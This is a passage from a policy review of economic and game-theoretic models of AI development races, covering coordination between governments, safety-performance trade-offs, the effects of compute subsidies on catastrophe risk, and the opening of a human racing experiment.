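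When c is 15, a country facing a cautious rival gets 70 if it stays cautious and 67 if it accelerates. Mutual caution is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, so this is a coordination game, and the countries could settle on either outcome.

Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With c at 15, a country does better by being cautious only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below 20%. In general, this limit is 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. If B rises from 40 to 80, the gain from better odds falls to 4, and both values of c then give a coordination game. With c at 15, the limit rises to about 73%, so a country can prefer caution even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to accelerate. A smaller prize gap therefore removes the temptation to cheat and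 makes caution less risky for a country that fears its rival will cheat.

The game also implies that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma because they think the danger is small compared with the prize. If they thought it was much larger than the gain from better odds of winning, mutual caution would be stable and mistrust would be the main obstacle to it. Warnings about AI might therefore change the game, but only if governments believe them.

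These results depend on the assumption that both countries suffer c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious country wins and builds the safer system. If they instead suffer c only when an accelerating country wins, then with the same A, B and x the prisoner's dilemma lasts until c reaches about 17, because a country that accelerates alone has a 30% chance of losing, in which case it causes no harm. Once c passes 40, caution is better even against a rival that accelerates, since the cautious country might still win and prevent the harm. A very large danger can therefore lead to a fragile truce if it comes from the racing itself, or to firm restraint if it comes from the winning system.

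### When the race lasts for years

Governments revise their AI policies often, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. While they wait, the countries earn returns on ordinary AI: C each if both are cautious, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

If each country has to pick one strategy and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

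((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the term in square brackets equals 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a developer has to earn about 0.22 more per round from caution than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the developer has to earn 2 more. Both conditions are hard to meet for a commercial technology, because a faster developer usually has better products to sell before AGI arrives.

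Countries that can react to each other have better prospects. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and from the next round on both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, this threat keeps them cautious as long as

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the right-hand side is 1.2, far below a cost of 10. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a player that cheats gets only one round of better odds before its rival notices. After that, it bears the full cost of a race with no advantage.

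That result assumes that the rival notices within one round. If it takes several, the cheating country keeps its better odds for longer, and the factor 1 − p becomes the chance that AGI arrives before anyone notices. With the same numbers, the threat still works if detection takes up to about 17 rounds. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, detection can take no more than two. Whether the threat works depends on how fast countries can detect cheating compared with how soon they expect AGI, so a government that becomes convinced that AGI is close has less reason to trust an agreement it had earlier accepted.

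A long wait can also discourage caution. As p approaches 1, the interim returns outweigh everything else, and cooperation lasts only if C is greater than D. If both countries earn more from ordinary AI when both accelerate, they will accelerate whatever they think about AGI. Cooperation also fails if the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma and everyone knows which round is the last. Neither country has a reason to be cautious in that round, so neither has one in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

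### Close rivals and what they know about each other

Unlike the RAND game, in which a country is either cautious or not, an older family of models lets developers choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the standard version. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, so the trade-off is strong: each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. The team with the best performance wins, and its AI works safely with a probability equal to the safety level it chose. If the AI fails, the disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

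A team values winning safely at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 minus "enmity", so enmity is the prize gap. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's equals the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard 0.3, which makes their performance equal. The laggard could overtake by cutting its safety further, but it would then win with less than a 30% chance of a safe outcome. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to cut. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the laggard prefers any gamble to losing, so the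 leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The leader in this example does all the damage because the laggard might overtake it. This explains why more teams can make a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and his co-authors found. If capabilities are spread evenly over some range, the best of two teams leads the other by a third of the range on average, while the best of five leads the second-best by only a sixth. Adding teams increases the danger most when taking risks matters more than skill. The researchers also found that the danger can grow when teams learn more about each other's capabilities, or even their own.

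Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the finding about information depends on an assumption. In the older model the team with the best performance always wins, however small its lead. They let luck play a part by setting the chance that country i beats country j at

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here k is performance and m is "decisiveness". At m = 0 the two countries are equally likely to win. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the leader's chance approaches 100%.

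Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a country's odds of winning. Countries are most careful when they don't know even their own capabilities, since they can't tell whether reducing safety would help. Learning about a rival's capabilities can make countries either more or less careful. If two countries discover that they are far apart, the leader has less need to take risks and the laggard has little to gain from them, but if they discover that they are nearly level, both cut safety sharply.

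The second effect is stronger when races are very decisive and enmity is high. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 3, enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster is about 27% when capabilities are public and 13% when each country knows only its own. As luck becomes more important, making capabilities public eventually makes the race safer. Nobody has measured how decisive a race to advanced AI would be, so this model supports neither publishing national capabilities nor hiding them.

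Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which both countries run dangerous tests along the way, so the loser's carelessness creates risk as well as the winner's. Each country is then less careful because safety is a public good. Everyone shares the benefit of one country's effort, so each country does less than it would if it bore all the risk it created.

The paper uses Cold War history to illustrate the role of information. The "missile gap" represents a race in which a country cannot check how far behind it is. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States knew that the two countries were close, and it hurried. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Most states that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty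 and do not race. These four cases, each with a different combination of gap and secrecy, illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. Some fit the model loosely. In the early space race, for example, the risk fell mainly on rockets and their crews, while the disaster in the model affects every state.

In all of these models the countries make one choice at the start. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, instead let states wait, and ask when they deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard close behind the leader may use it early, as a gamble for advantage. If it then draws level, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls.

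This seems to contradict the earlier result that close races are the most dangerous. In both models, a hostile laggard just behind a leader is dangerous, but the models differ in what happens when the laggard catches up. In the older model, it becomes the leader's equal, and both sides cut safety to get the last bit of performance. In the newer one, it has the technology and does not need to rush. This matters for policy because the older model implies that a leader should widen its lead, while the newer one implies that, between bitter enemies, the lead itself can be dangerous. The newer model seems closer to how governments use AI, since several countries can deploy similar systems, but the older one fits better if a single system would decide everything.

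Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose that deploying early gains a laggard 30 and a disaster costs it 100. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the expected cost is 50, so the laggard waits. If researchers reduce the chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to 20 and the laggard deploys. The risk has risen from zero to 20% because the technology improved. Economists call this risk compensation, and it applies to technologies that were previously too dangerous for anyone to use. Better safety has no such drawback for a technology that states already deploy at full speed.

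### Racing and pacing as rival equilibria

In September 2026, after leading AI executives had called for slower development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when competitors would slow down without a government making them. They model two firms but suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster never falls as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with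 its rival's. "Racing" means advancing at full speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

The result turns on two costs of slowing down. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of its own. A firm that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these with an "effective hazard" that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the safety line:

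- When the hazard is below the first cost, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because either firm would gain by breaking away.
- When it lies between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When it is above the second cost, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the costs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Firms that start level each earn 0.40 if they all pace and about 0.34 if they all race. But a firm with a small lead cannot bring about the better outcome by pacing first. If its rival races and catches up, the leader then has to race too, and it earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start. This is the same coordination game as before, except that the players can observe and respond to each other.

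The middle range depends on the pace of safety research. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the hazard is higher or firms are more patient. But even when safety progress is close to the maximum development speed, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard is small enough. In both this model and the RAND game, competitors race hardest when they believe the danger is modest.

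Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension, a firm keeps a model hidden for some time before deploying it, so a firm that breaks away can build a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate hazards, pacing then survives only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard above the safety line, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Agreements between competitors who see a moderate danger therefore most need inspection.

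This is compatible with the finding that openness can be harmful, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider what rivals know about each other's starting strength, from which they can judge how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether rivals can see each other's conduct and so decide whether to retaliate. An agreement might reasonably let inspectors confirm that nobody has launched a forbidden training run without revealing to either side how good the other's models are, though the two kinds of information may be hard to separate in practice.

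### How much the contest adds to the speed

Even without a prize for being first, a race can be dangerous because a developer that bears only part of the risk it creates will go too fast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this externality from the effect of a prize. The players are again AI companies, not states.

In one model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would put in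 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

A racing lab needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify a month's delay than a lab under a common rule does. Each lab discounts the future by 0.25% a month, so under a common rule a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated risk by at least 0.25%. A racing lab counts only the third of the extra risk that it bears itself, so the reduction must be three times as large, or 0.75%. The fear of losing the commercial prize adds another 7.5%, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the risk by about 8.3%.

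Gan then removes the two forces one at a time and measures how much of the gap in catastrophe risk disappears. The share attributed to the contest depends on whether it is removed first or second.

| Contest's share of the gap | If full-speed risk is 75% | If full-speed risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

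The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the risk gives every private gain from speed, including the gain from beating its rivals, three times the weight it would otherwise have. Removing either force therefore removes much of the damage that the other does. The 91% alone overstates how much the contest matters. At the lower risk level, the externality accounts for more than half of the gap on average. A policy that shrank the prize for being first would still leave labs with a reason to go too fast.

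These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that speed the other forces don't, and its large share is partly a result of this method. No contest strength reproduces the assumed speed if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but they ask about AI in general, and the risk from a rushed takeoff should be higher.

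The near-halt under the common rule also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing while capability research is on hold. If it did not, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. The direction of two results is more reliable than any of the percentages. When one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. When every lab publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead and all of them choose the slow pace. Real publication is late and incomplete, and it helps foreign rivals too, but the result shows why spillovers that narrow the prize gap can also reduce the pressure to hurry.

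Gan examines restraint between governments in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A country that slows its own labs while others continue is exposed to foreign progress and may even raise the risk for the world. Mutual restraint benefits both countries, and they can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains.

That condition becomes harder to meet with time. As compute grows, a country has less time to respond to a secret advance, so the two sides have to monitor each other more closely, at greater cost. In an example where the leader begins with 12 months to respond, voluntary cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Cooperation can end before the laggard has caught up. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response or safety commitments that each side can verify would make it last longer. The exact month means little,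 but the mechanism is the same as in the repeated RAND game, where detection has to be fast compared with the arrival of AGI. An agreement may therefore need to become stricter over time.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models treat the benefits of AI as a prize that goes mostly to whoever finishes first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they combine the gains from developing AGI with the gains from its diffusion, which countries might pursue separately. They also leave out the possibility that coming second is better because a latecomer can copy what works and avoid expensive mistakes. If B were 110 and A still 100, accelerating would worsen a country's prospects by 2 even before subtracting the shared cost, so there would be no race. Market evidence is needed to tell whether first place in AI has been worth more than second so far.

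The models treat each state as a single decision-maker. The RAND game assumes that each government directs its country's companies and can always speed them up by moving resources away from safety. This describes the United States poorly, because private firms there make their own plans. In Gan's calculation, a lab requires a far larger reduction in risk than the industry as a whole before it will accept delay, so two governments might agree on caution while the labs in each country kept racing. An agreement between states would then work only as far as each government could control its own companies. The models can also err in the other direction, because a government accountable for all the damage from a disaster may be more careful than any firm in its territory.

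The models also assume that the players know the payoffs, and in the RAND game both countries agree on them. Suppose one government puts the shared cost at 15 and the other at 10, each knows the other's estimate, and everything else is as in the first example. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one would have stayed cautious if its rival had shared its estimate, but it now expects 43 from caution and 55 from accelerating, so it accelerates too. Because one sceptical government is enough to start the race, evidence of danger encourages restraint most if it convinces the less worried government. It may have no effect if it alarms only the one that was already prepared to wait.

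## Models of subsidies: when public money raises or lowers safety

In racing models, each player chooses how careful to be. Real governments mostly act less directly, by changing what firms pay for chips, electricity and research. The effect on safety depends on how firms respond, which economists try to predict from the firms' incentives.

### Why a government would subsidise an exporter

Economists long regarded export subsidies as a gift to foreign buyers, because in a market with many competing sellers a subsidy lowers the price abroad at the expense of taxpayers at home. In the early 1980s Barbara Spencer and James Brander found an exception for industries in which a few firms earn high profits. In their theory, known as strategic trade policy, a subsidy can more than pay for itself by shifting profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one.

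*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) models two firms from different countries that sell the same product in a third country. The governments set their subsidies first, and then each firm decides how much to sell. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold. Without subsidies, each firm sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If the home government pays its firm 3 for each unit exported, the firm sells 6 units, the foreign firm cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The home firm now earns 18 from its customers, and the foreign firm earns only 9. The home firm also receives 18 from its government, but this is a transfer within the country, so the country's net gain is 2.

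The firm could not have achieved this just by announcing that it would sell 6 units. The rival knows that if it cut back to 3, an unsubsidised firm would make the most money by selling 4.5. The subsidy makes 6 the most profitable amount to sell, so the rival believes the firm will sell 6 and cuts back.

The foreign government can make the same calculation. The table gives each country's profit minus its subsidy, with the home country first.

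| | Foreign government does not subsidise | Foreign government subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| Home government does not subsidise | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Home government subsidises | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each government does better if it subsidises, whether or not the other does, so both subsidise and get 10 instead of 16. Only the buyers gain, because they pay 2 instead of 4. In *Strategic Trade Policy*, Spencer and Brander (2008) give an aircraft example with the same structure and point out that a trade agreement could get both governments out of this prisoner's dilemma.

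A small subsidy can have a large effect if the market has room for only one firm. In one example, Boeing or Airbus would earn 50 by building a new aircraft alone, but each would lose 5 if both built it. If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6, Airbus makes at least 1 whatever Boeing does, so it enters, Boeing stays out, and Europe has paid 6 to secure a profit of 50. If the United States makes the same promise to Boeing, both firms build the aircraft, and Europe and the United States each lose 5 overall.

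*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) applies the argument to research, which more closely resembles competition in AI. A research subsidy commits the home firm to a larger research programme, and the foreign firm responds with a smaller one. If both governments subsidize research, both countries again end up worse off than if neither had.

The argument depends on the rival cutting back, which is doubtful in AI. Brander and Spencer assume that selling one more unit is worth less to a firm when its rival sells more, and they warn that their results can reverse if this is false. In a race for a single prize, a developer may have more reason to hurry when its rival speeds up, as a country does in RAND's game. The theory also covers only profits and the cost of subsidies, not harm to anyone else, so it can explain why governments would subsidise AI but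 cannot predict the effect on safety.

### How developers divide their compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add safety to the problem. Several developers buy compute at a price r per unit. Each divides its compute between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ), with these results:

performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive compute is in each use. The exponent β measures how quickly performance grows as a developer puts more compute into it, and α does the same for safety. If α is 0.5, a developer must quadruple its safety compute to double its safety. The exponent θ measures the safety-performance trade-off. When θ is positive, a more capable system needs more safety work to stay equally safe. When θ is negative, better performance makes a system safer, which could be true of products such as self-driving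 cars if customers buy only those that are both capable and safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 3 has a 75% chance of beating a rival with a performance of 1. Safety, s, is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a developer with an s of 4 has an 80% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster, so two developers with an s of 4 have a 64% chance of avoiding disaster. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

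The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. Each developer chooses its two amounts of compute to maximise its expected payoff, which is

(chance of safety × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

When developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Substituting the first equation into the second shows why: if a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety odds are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θβ is greater than α, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

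With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of safety by about 0.84 at θ = 1.5 and by about 1.19 at θ = 0.5. An 80% chance of safety would fall to 77% in the first case and rise to 83% in the second.

This calculation shows only the returns to scale. In equilibrium, developers facing a lower price also change how they divide their compute. Suppose two developers have A = 10, B = 1 and d = 0.5, θ is 1.5 and compute first costs 0.36 per unit. Each developer's equilibrium odds of safety are then about 12 to 1. Halving the price for both lowers the odds to about 11 to 1. This is a fall of 8%, compared with the 16% that scale alone would cause, because the developers move some compute towards safety. The chance of disaster rises from 14.8% to 15.9%. With θ at 0.5, the same price cut lowers the chance of disaster by about 2.5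 percentage points.

### A subsidy for one developer or for both

A subsidy for a single developer works differently, because it also changes who is likely to win. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, but a small one may raise it. The next table applies their equations to the same two developers, with θ at 1.5.

| Discount on compute | Chance of disaster if one developer gets it | Chance of disaster if both get it |
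|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 15.2% | 15.9% |
| 90% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

When one developer gets a 50% discount on compute, it uses the discount to compete harder. Its rival spends almost the same on performance but cuts its safety compute by about 5%, because it is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a disaster. With a 99% discount, the subsidised developer has about an 84% chance of winning. More performance would now improve its odds less, so it puts about four-fifths of its extra compute into safety.

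In this example, the discount has to reach roughly 90% before the chance of disaster returns to its original level. Few industrial subsidies are that generous; the federal tax credit for American chip plants, for example, covers 35% of investment. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that a large subsidy may not have this effect if developers value performance for its own sake. AI companies charge more for better models even when no competitor is close behind, so a company with almost free compute might well keep building more capable systems.

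In a subsidy race, each government subsidizes its own developer, so both developers get the discount. The second column then applies, and bigger subsidies always mean more danger when θ is above the dividing line. A government may expect to lower the risk by putting its own developer far ahead, but it would raise the risk if its rival also paid subsidies.

With the same numbers, a country would lose if its government started such a race by paying half of its developer's compute bill. The subsidy costs about 0.086 and raises the developer's expected payoff by only about 0.060. Two evenly matched developers in this contest have little reason to change their spending on performance when one of them gets a modest advantage, so the rival doesn't retreat and the country doesn't gain the profit that covers the subsidy in strategic trade theory. A government might still subsidise for security or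 jobs, or because it wrongly expects its rival to give up.

### Which developer to fund

Governments usually cannot fund one developer heavily enough to make the others irrelevant, so it matters which one they choose. Jensen and colleagues compared the effects of halving the price of compute for different developers when one was twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance. When the trade-off between safety and performance was moderately strong, subsidizing the more productive developer gave the safest result, because a bigger lead let it spend more on safety. When the trade-off was very strong, the safest policy was to subsidize neither. When it was weak and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidizing the less productive developer was better than subsidizing the more productive one, because a wider gap pushed the less productive developer to skimp on safety.

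A government can reduce safety by funding the more cautious developer. Suppose one developer expects twice the loss from a disaster that its rival expects. If the government funds this cautious developer, the less cautious one cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the cautious one may not be able to make up for that. If the government funds the less cautious developer instead, that developer is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its cautious rival is unwilling to cut much. In one of the paper's examples, funding the less cautious developer was safer than funding the cautious one, however strong the trade-off between safety and performance. In another, where safety was ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, funding the cautious developer was safer when the trade-off was strong.

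A developer may also be cautious because it believes safety is hard to achieve. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, funding this developer is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If their beliefs differ only a little, funding the more worried developer often lowers safety. A government that wants to support its most careful company would therefore need to know why that company is careful and how careless its competitors are.

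The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so the researchers solved them by computer for many combinations of values and kept only the results that held for every combination. They call these results robust observations, not proofs. The model also assumes a single outside body that sets prices to increase safety, whereas a real subsidy race involves several governments with other aims.

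### Funding more developers

A government that wants a national champion may have to help create one, which adds a competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if a fixed amount of money is spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

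There is also a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

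Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they put enough of the extra money into safety, but more likely if there are more firms than that. A grant per firm that helps in an industry of two or three developers can therefore do harm in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

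National programmes tend to add competitors, since each government wants at least one developer of its own. In Gan's calibrated takeoff model, two racing labs put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% chance, and four put in 95%, the most they can, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as the number grows, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

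The two models differ in where a newcomer's resources come from. In the NBER model, firms share a fixed pool, as they would if governments divided up a limited supply of chips. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own compute, which is closer to a state building new data centres for a national champion. Risk rises with the number of developers in both models, so this result doesn't depend on whether the subsidy creates new capacity or only reallocates existing capacity.

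A public developer that refuses to race could be an exception. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve outcomes under some conditions, and UChicago Harris adds that such a project would also encourage private firms to be more careful. The public developer would have to stay cautious while falling behind, which may be hard for a government that has promised its voters leadership in AI.

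### Paying for safety instead of compute

The most direct way to keep a subsidy from raising the risk of disaster is to subsidise only safety work. In the example with two developers and θ at 1.5, halving the price of all compute raises the chance of disaster from 14.8% to 15.9%, while halving the price of safety compute alone lowers it to 12.7%. Each developer, now safer, also puts about 15% more compute into performance, which offsets some of the benefit.

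Gan finds the same kind of offset. He raises the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. Racing labs respond by moving all their remaining compute from customers to capability research, which rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. In a second test, safety research becomes 25% more productive. At the original speed, this would cut the chance of catastrophe to 63%, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

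Public money can also go to safety research that every developer can use. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would make pacing easier to sustain without making any developer faster. Gan's offset suggests that developers would use some of the new knowledge to go faster, but a partial offset still leaves the public safer. The cost of shared research also doesn't grow with the number of developers.

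Subsidising chips for safety alone is difficult because a developer can use the same chips to make a model safer or more capable. Jensen and colleagues recognise this and suggest future work on contracts that offer a developer cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract depends on the government's ability to check how the developer uses the chips. A company could also claim the subsidy for safety work it would have done anyway. If a lab already spends 5% of its compute on safety and the government offers to pay for that 5%, the lab gains money for other purposes without doing any more safety work.

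### Rewards or sanctions

A government can also reward safe conduct or punish unsafe conduct. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a race of many rounds. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of safety and move faster than safe ones, but each risks a disaster that would destroy all its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

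If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, the outcomes depend on the chance of disaster:

- Above 78%, safe development is better for the group and developers tend to adopt it without any incentive.
- Between 33% and 78%, safe development is better for the group, but developers copy the unsafe ones because they win more often.
- Below 33%, the group does better by taking the risk.

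Intervention is needed only in the middle range. Sanctions that slow unsafe developers usually reduce unsafe conduct there more than rewards do, and they can work even when they slow the developer that imposes them as much as its target. Rewards, which speed up safe developers, work better only when the developer giving them loses a lot of speed and the recipient gains much more. For example, if a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to give a safe partner 3, the chance of disaster at which rewarders tend to displace unsafe developers falls from 78% to 44%.

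In the low-risk range, very effective sanctions do damage by stopping developers from taking risks that would have benefited the group. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when there is good evidence that it is dangerous.

The case for rewards is weaker for advanced AI than in this model, because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk. The "group" whose welfare improves therefore consists of developers. If a disaster also harmed the public, taking risks would be worthwhile over a smaller range, and the danger of over-regulation would shrink too.

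In another respect, the model may understate how well rewards work. In the model, developers pay for the incentives themselves, and those that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so few developers give rewards. A government that pays from taxes avoids this problem and can keep offering rewards for as long as voters allow. But it could not easily punish a developer in another country, so rewards at home and agreements abroad are the more practical combination.

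### Who keeps the money

Even a well-designed subsidy may end up with someone other than the intended recipient. In the model by Xu and colleagues, for example, the developer can raise its licence fee by more than the subsidy. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how much technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its AI model easier to adapt, but also helps its customer switch to a rival later.

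The fee rises in this way when the customer's experience with the model matters a lot and the developer would otherwise have kept the fee low. The higher fee leaves the customer with less experience, so the developer publishes less to keep the customer from switching. The model is then harder to adapt, the customer invests less in it, and society is worse off even before counting the government's spending.

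If experience matters less, a small subsidy can have the opposite effect. A developer that was charging the high fee and restricting information may decide to publish everything, earn what it can now and let the customer leave. Both developers, the customer and the final users then gain. Because the developer can choose between only two fees, the price may jump more than it would in a real market, where fees can change gradually. The model also has no measure of safety, so it shows where the money goes but not whether the developer spends it carefully.

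A subsidy for compute can leak in a similar way. If chipmakers cannot increase production quickly, helping developers buy chips mostly raises the price, and much of the money goes to the chipmakers. Developers without a subsidy then pay more. In a subsidy race, both governments could spend heavily while their developers ended up with about as many chips as they would have had anyway. This would waste public money but also do less harm to safety than the models predict.

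### What nobody has measured

The direction of most of these results depends on quantities that nobody has measured for frontier AI.

| Quantity | What depends on it | What researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| θ compared with α/β | Whether cheaper compute raises or lowers safety | Evidence that performance, and scores on some safety tests, grow with compute; no measurement of θ |
| Critical number of firms | Whether more money per firm raises or lowers risk | No estimate |
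| Response of a rival developer | Whether a subsidy can pay for itself | An assumption in each model |
| Effect of speed on the chance of winning the prize | How far developers race | A value Gan chose to reproduce an assumed racing speed |
| Extra speed from skipping safety work, and the resulting chance of disaster | Whether rewards or sanctions work better | Illustrative values |
| Value of experience with one model | Whether the developer or its customer benefits from a subsidy | No estimate; Xu and colleagues propose an experiment |

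Measuring how much experience is worth would be easier than closing some of the other gaps. Xu and colleagues suggest giving application teams different amounts of practice with one developer's model, then comparing what it costs them to complete new tasks at the same quality. The experiment would be cheap compared with any national AI programme.

Comparing θ with α/β is harder. A government could do it without all three numbers if it knew whether systems become safer or more dangerous when developers increase their safety and performance budgets in the same proportion. Safety tests offer a partial answer. Jensen and colleagues cite work which found that language models trained to be harmless improved with size at about the same rate as those trained to be helpful, which would favour cheaper compute. But a harmlessness score measures how a language model answers questions, while the comparison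 depends on the odds of a disaster. Systems could do better on every such test while the damage they could cause grew faster.

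## Experiments and simulation games: how people behave in a race

Models of racing assume that developers calculate which choice has the highest payoff and make it. Real people may be more careful than these models predict, or they may copy a rival without calculating the payoffs. Researchers have studied this by paying volunteers to race each other and by having people act out an AI race in role-playing games.

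### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to each run a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

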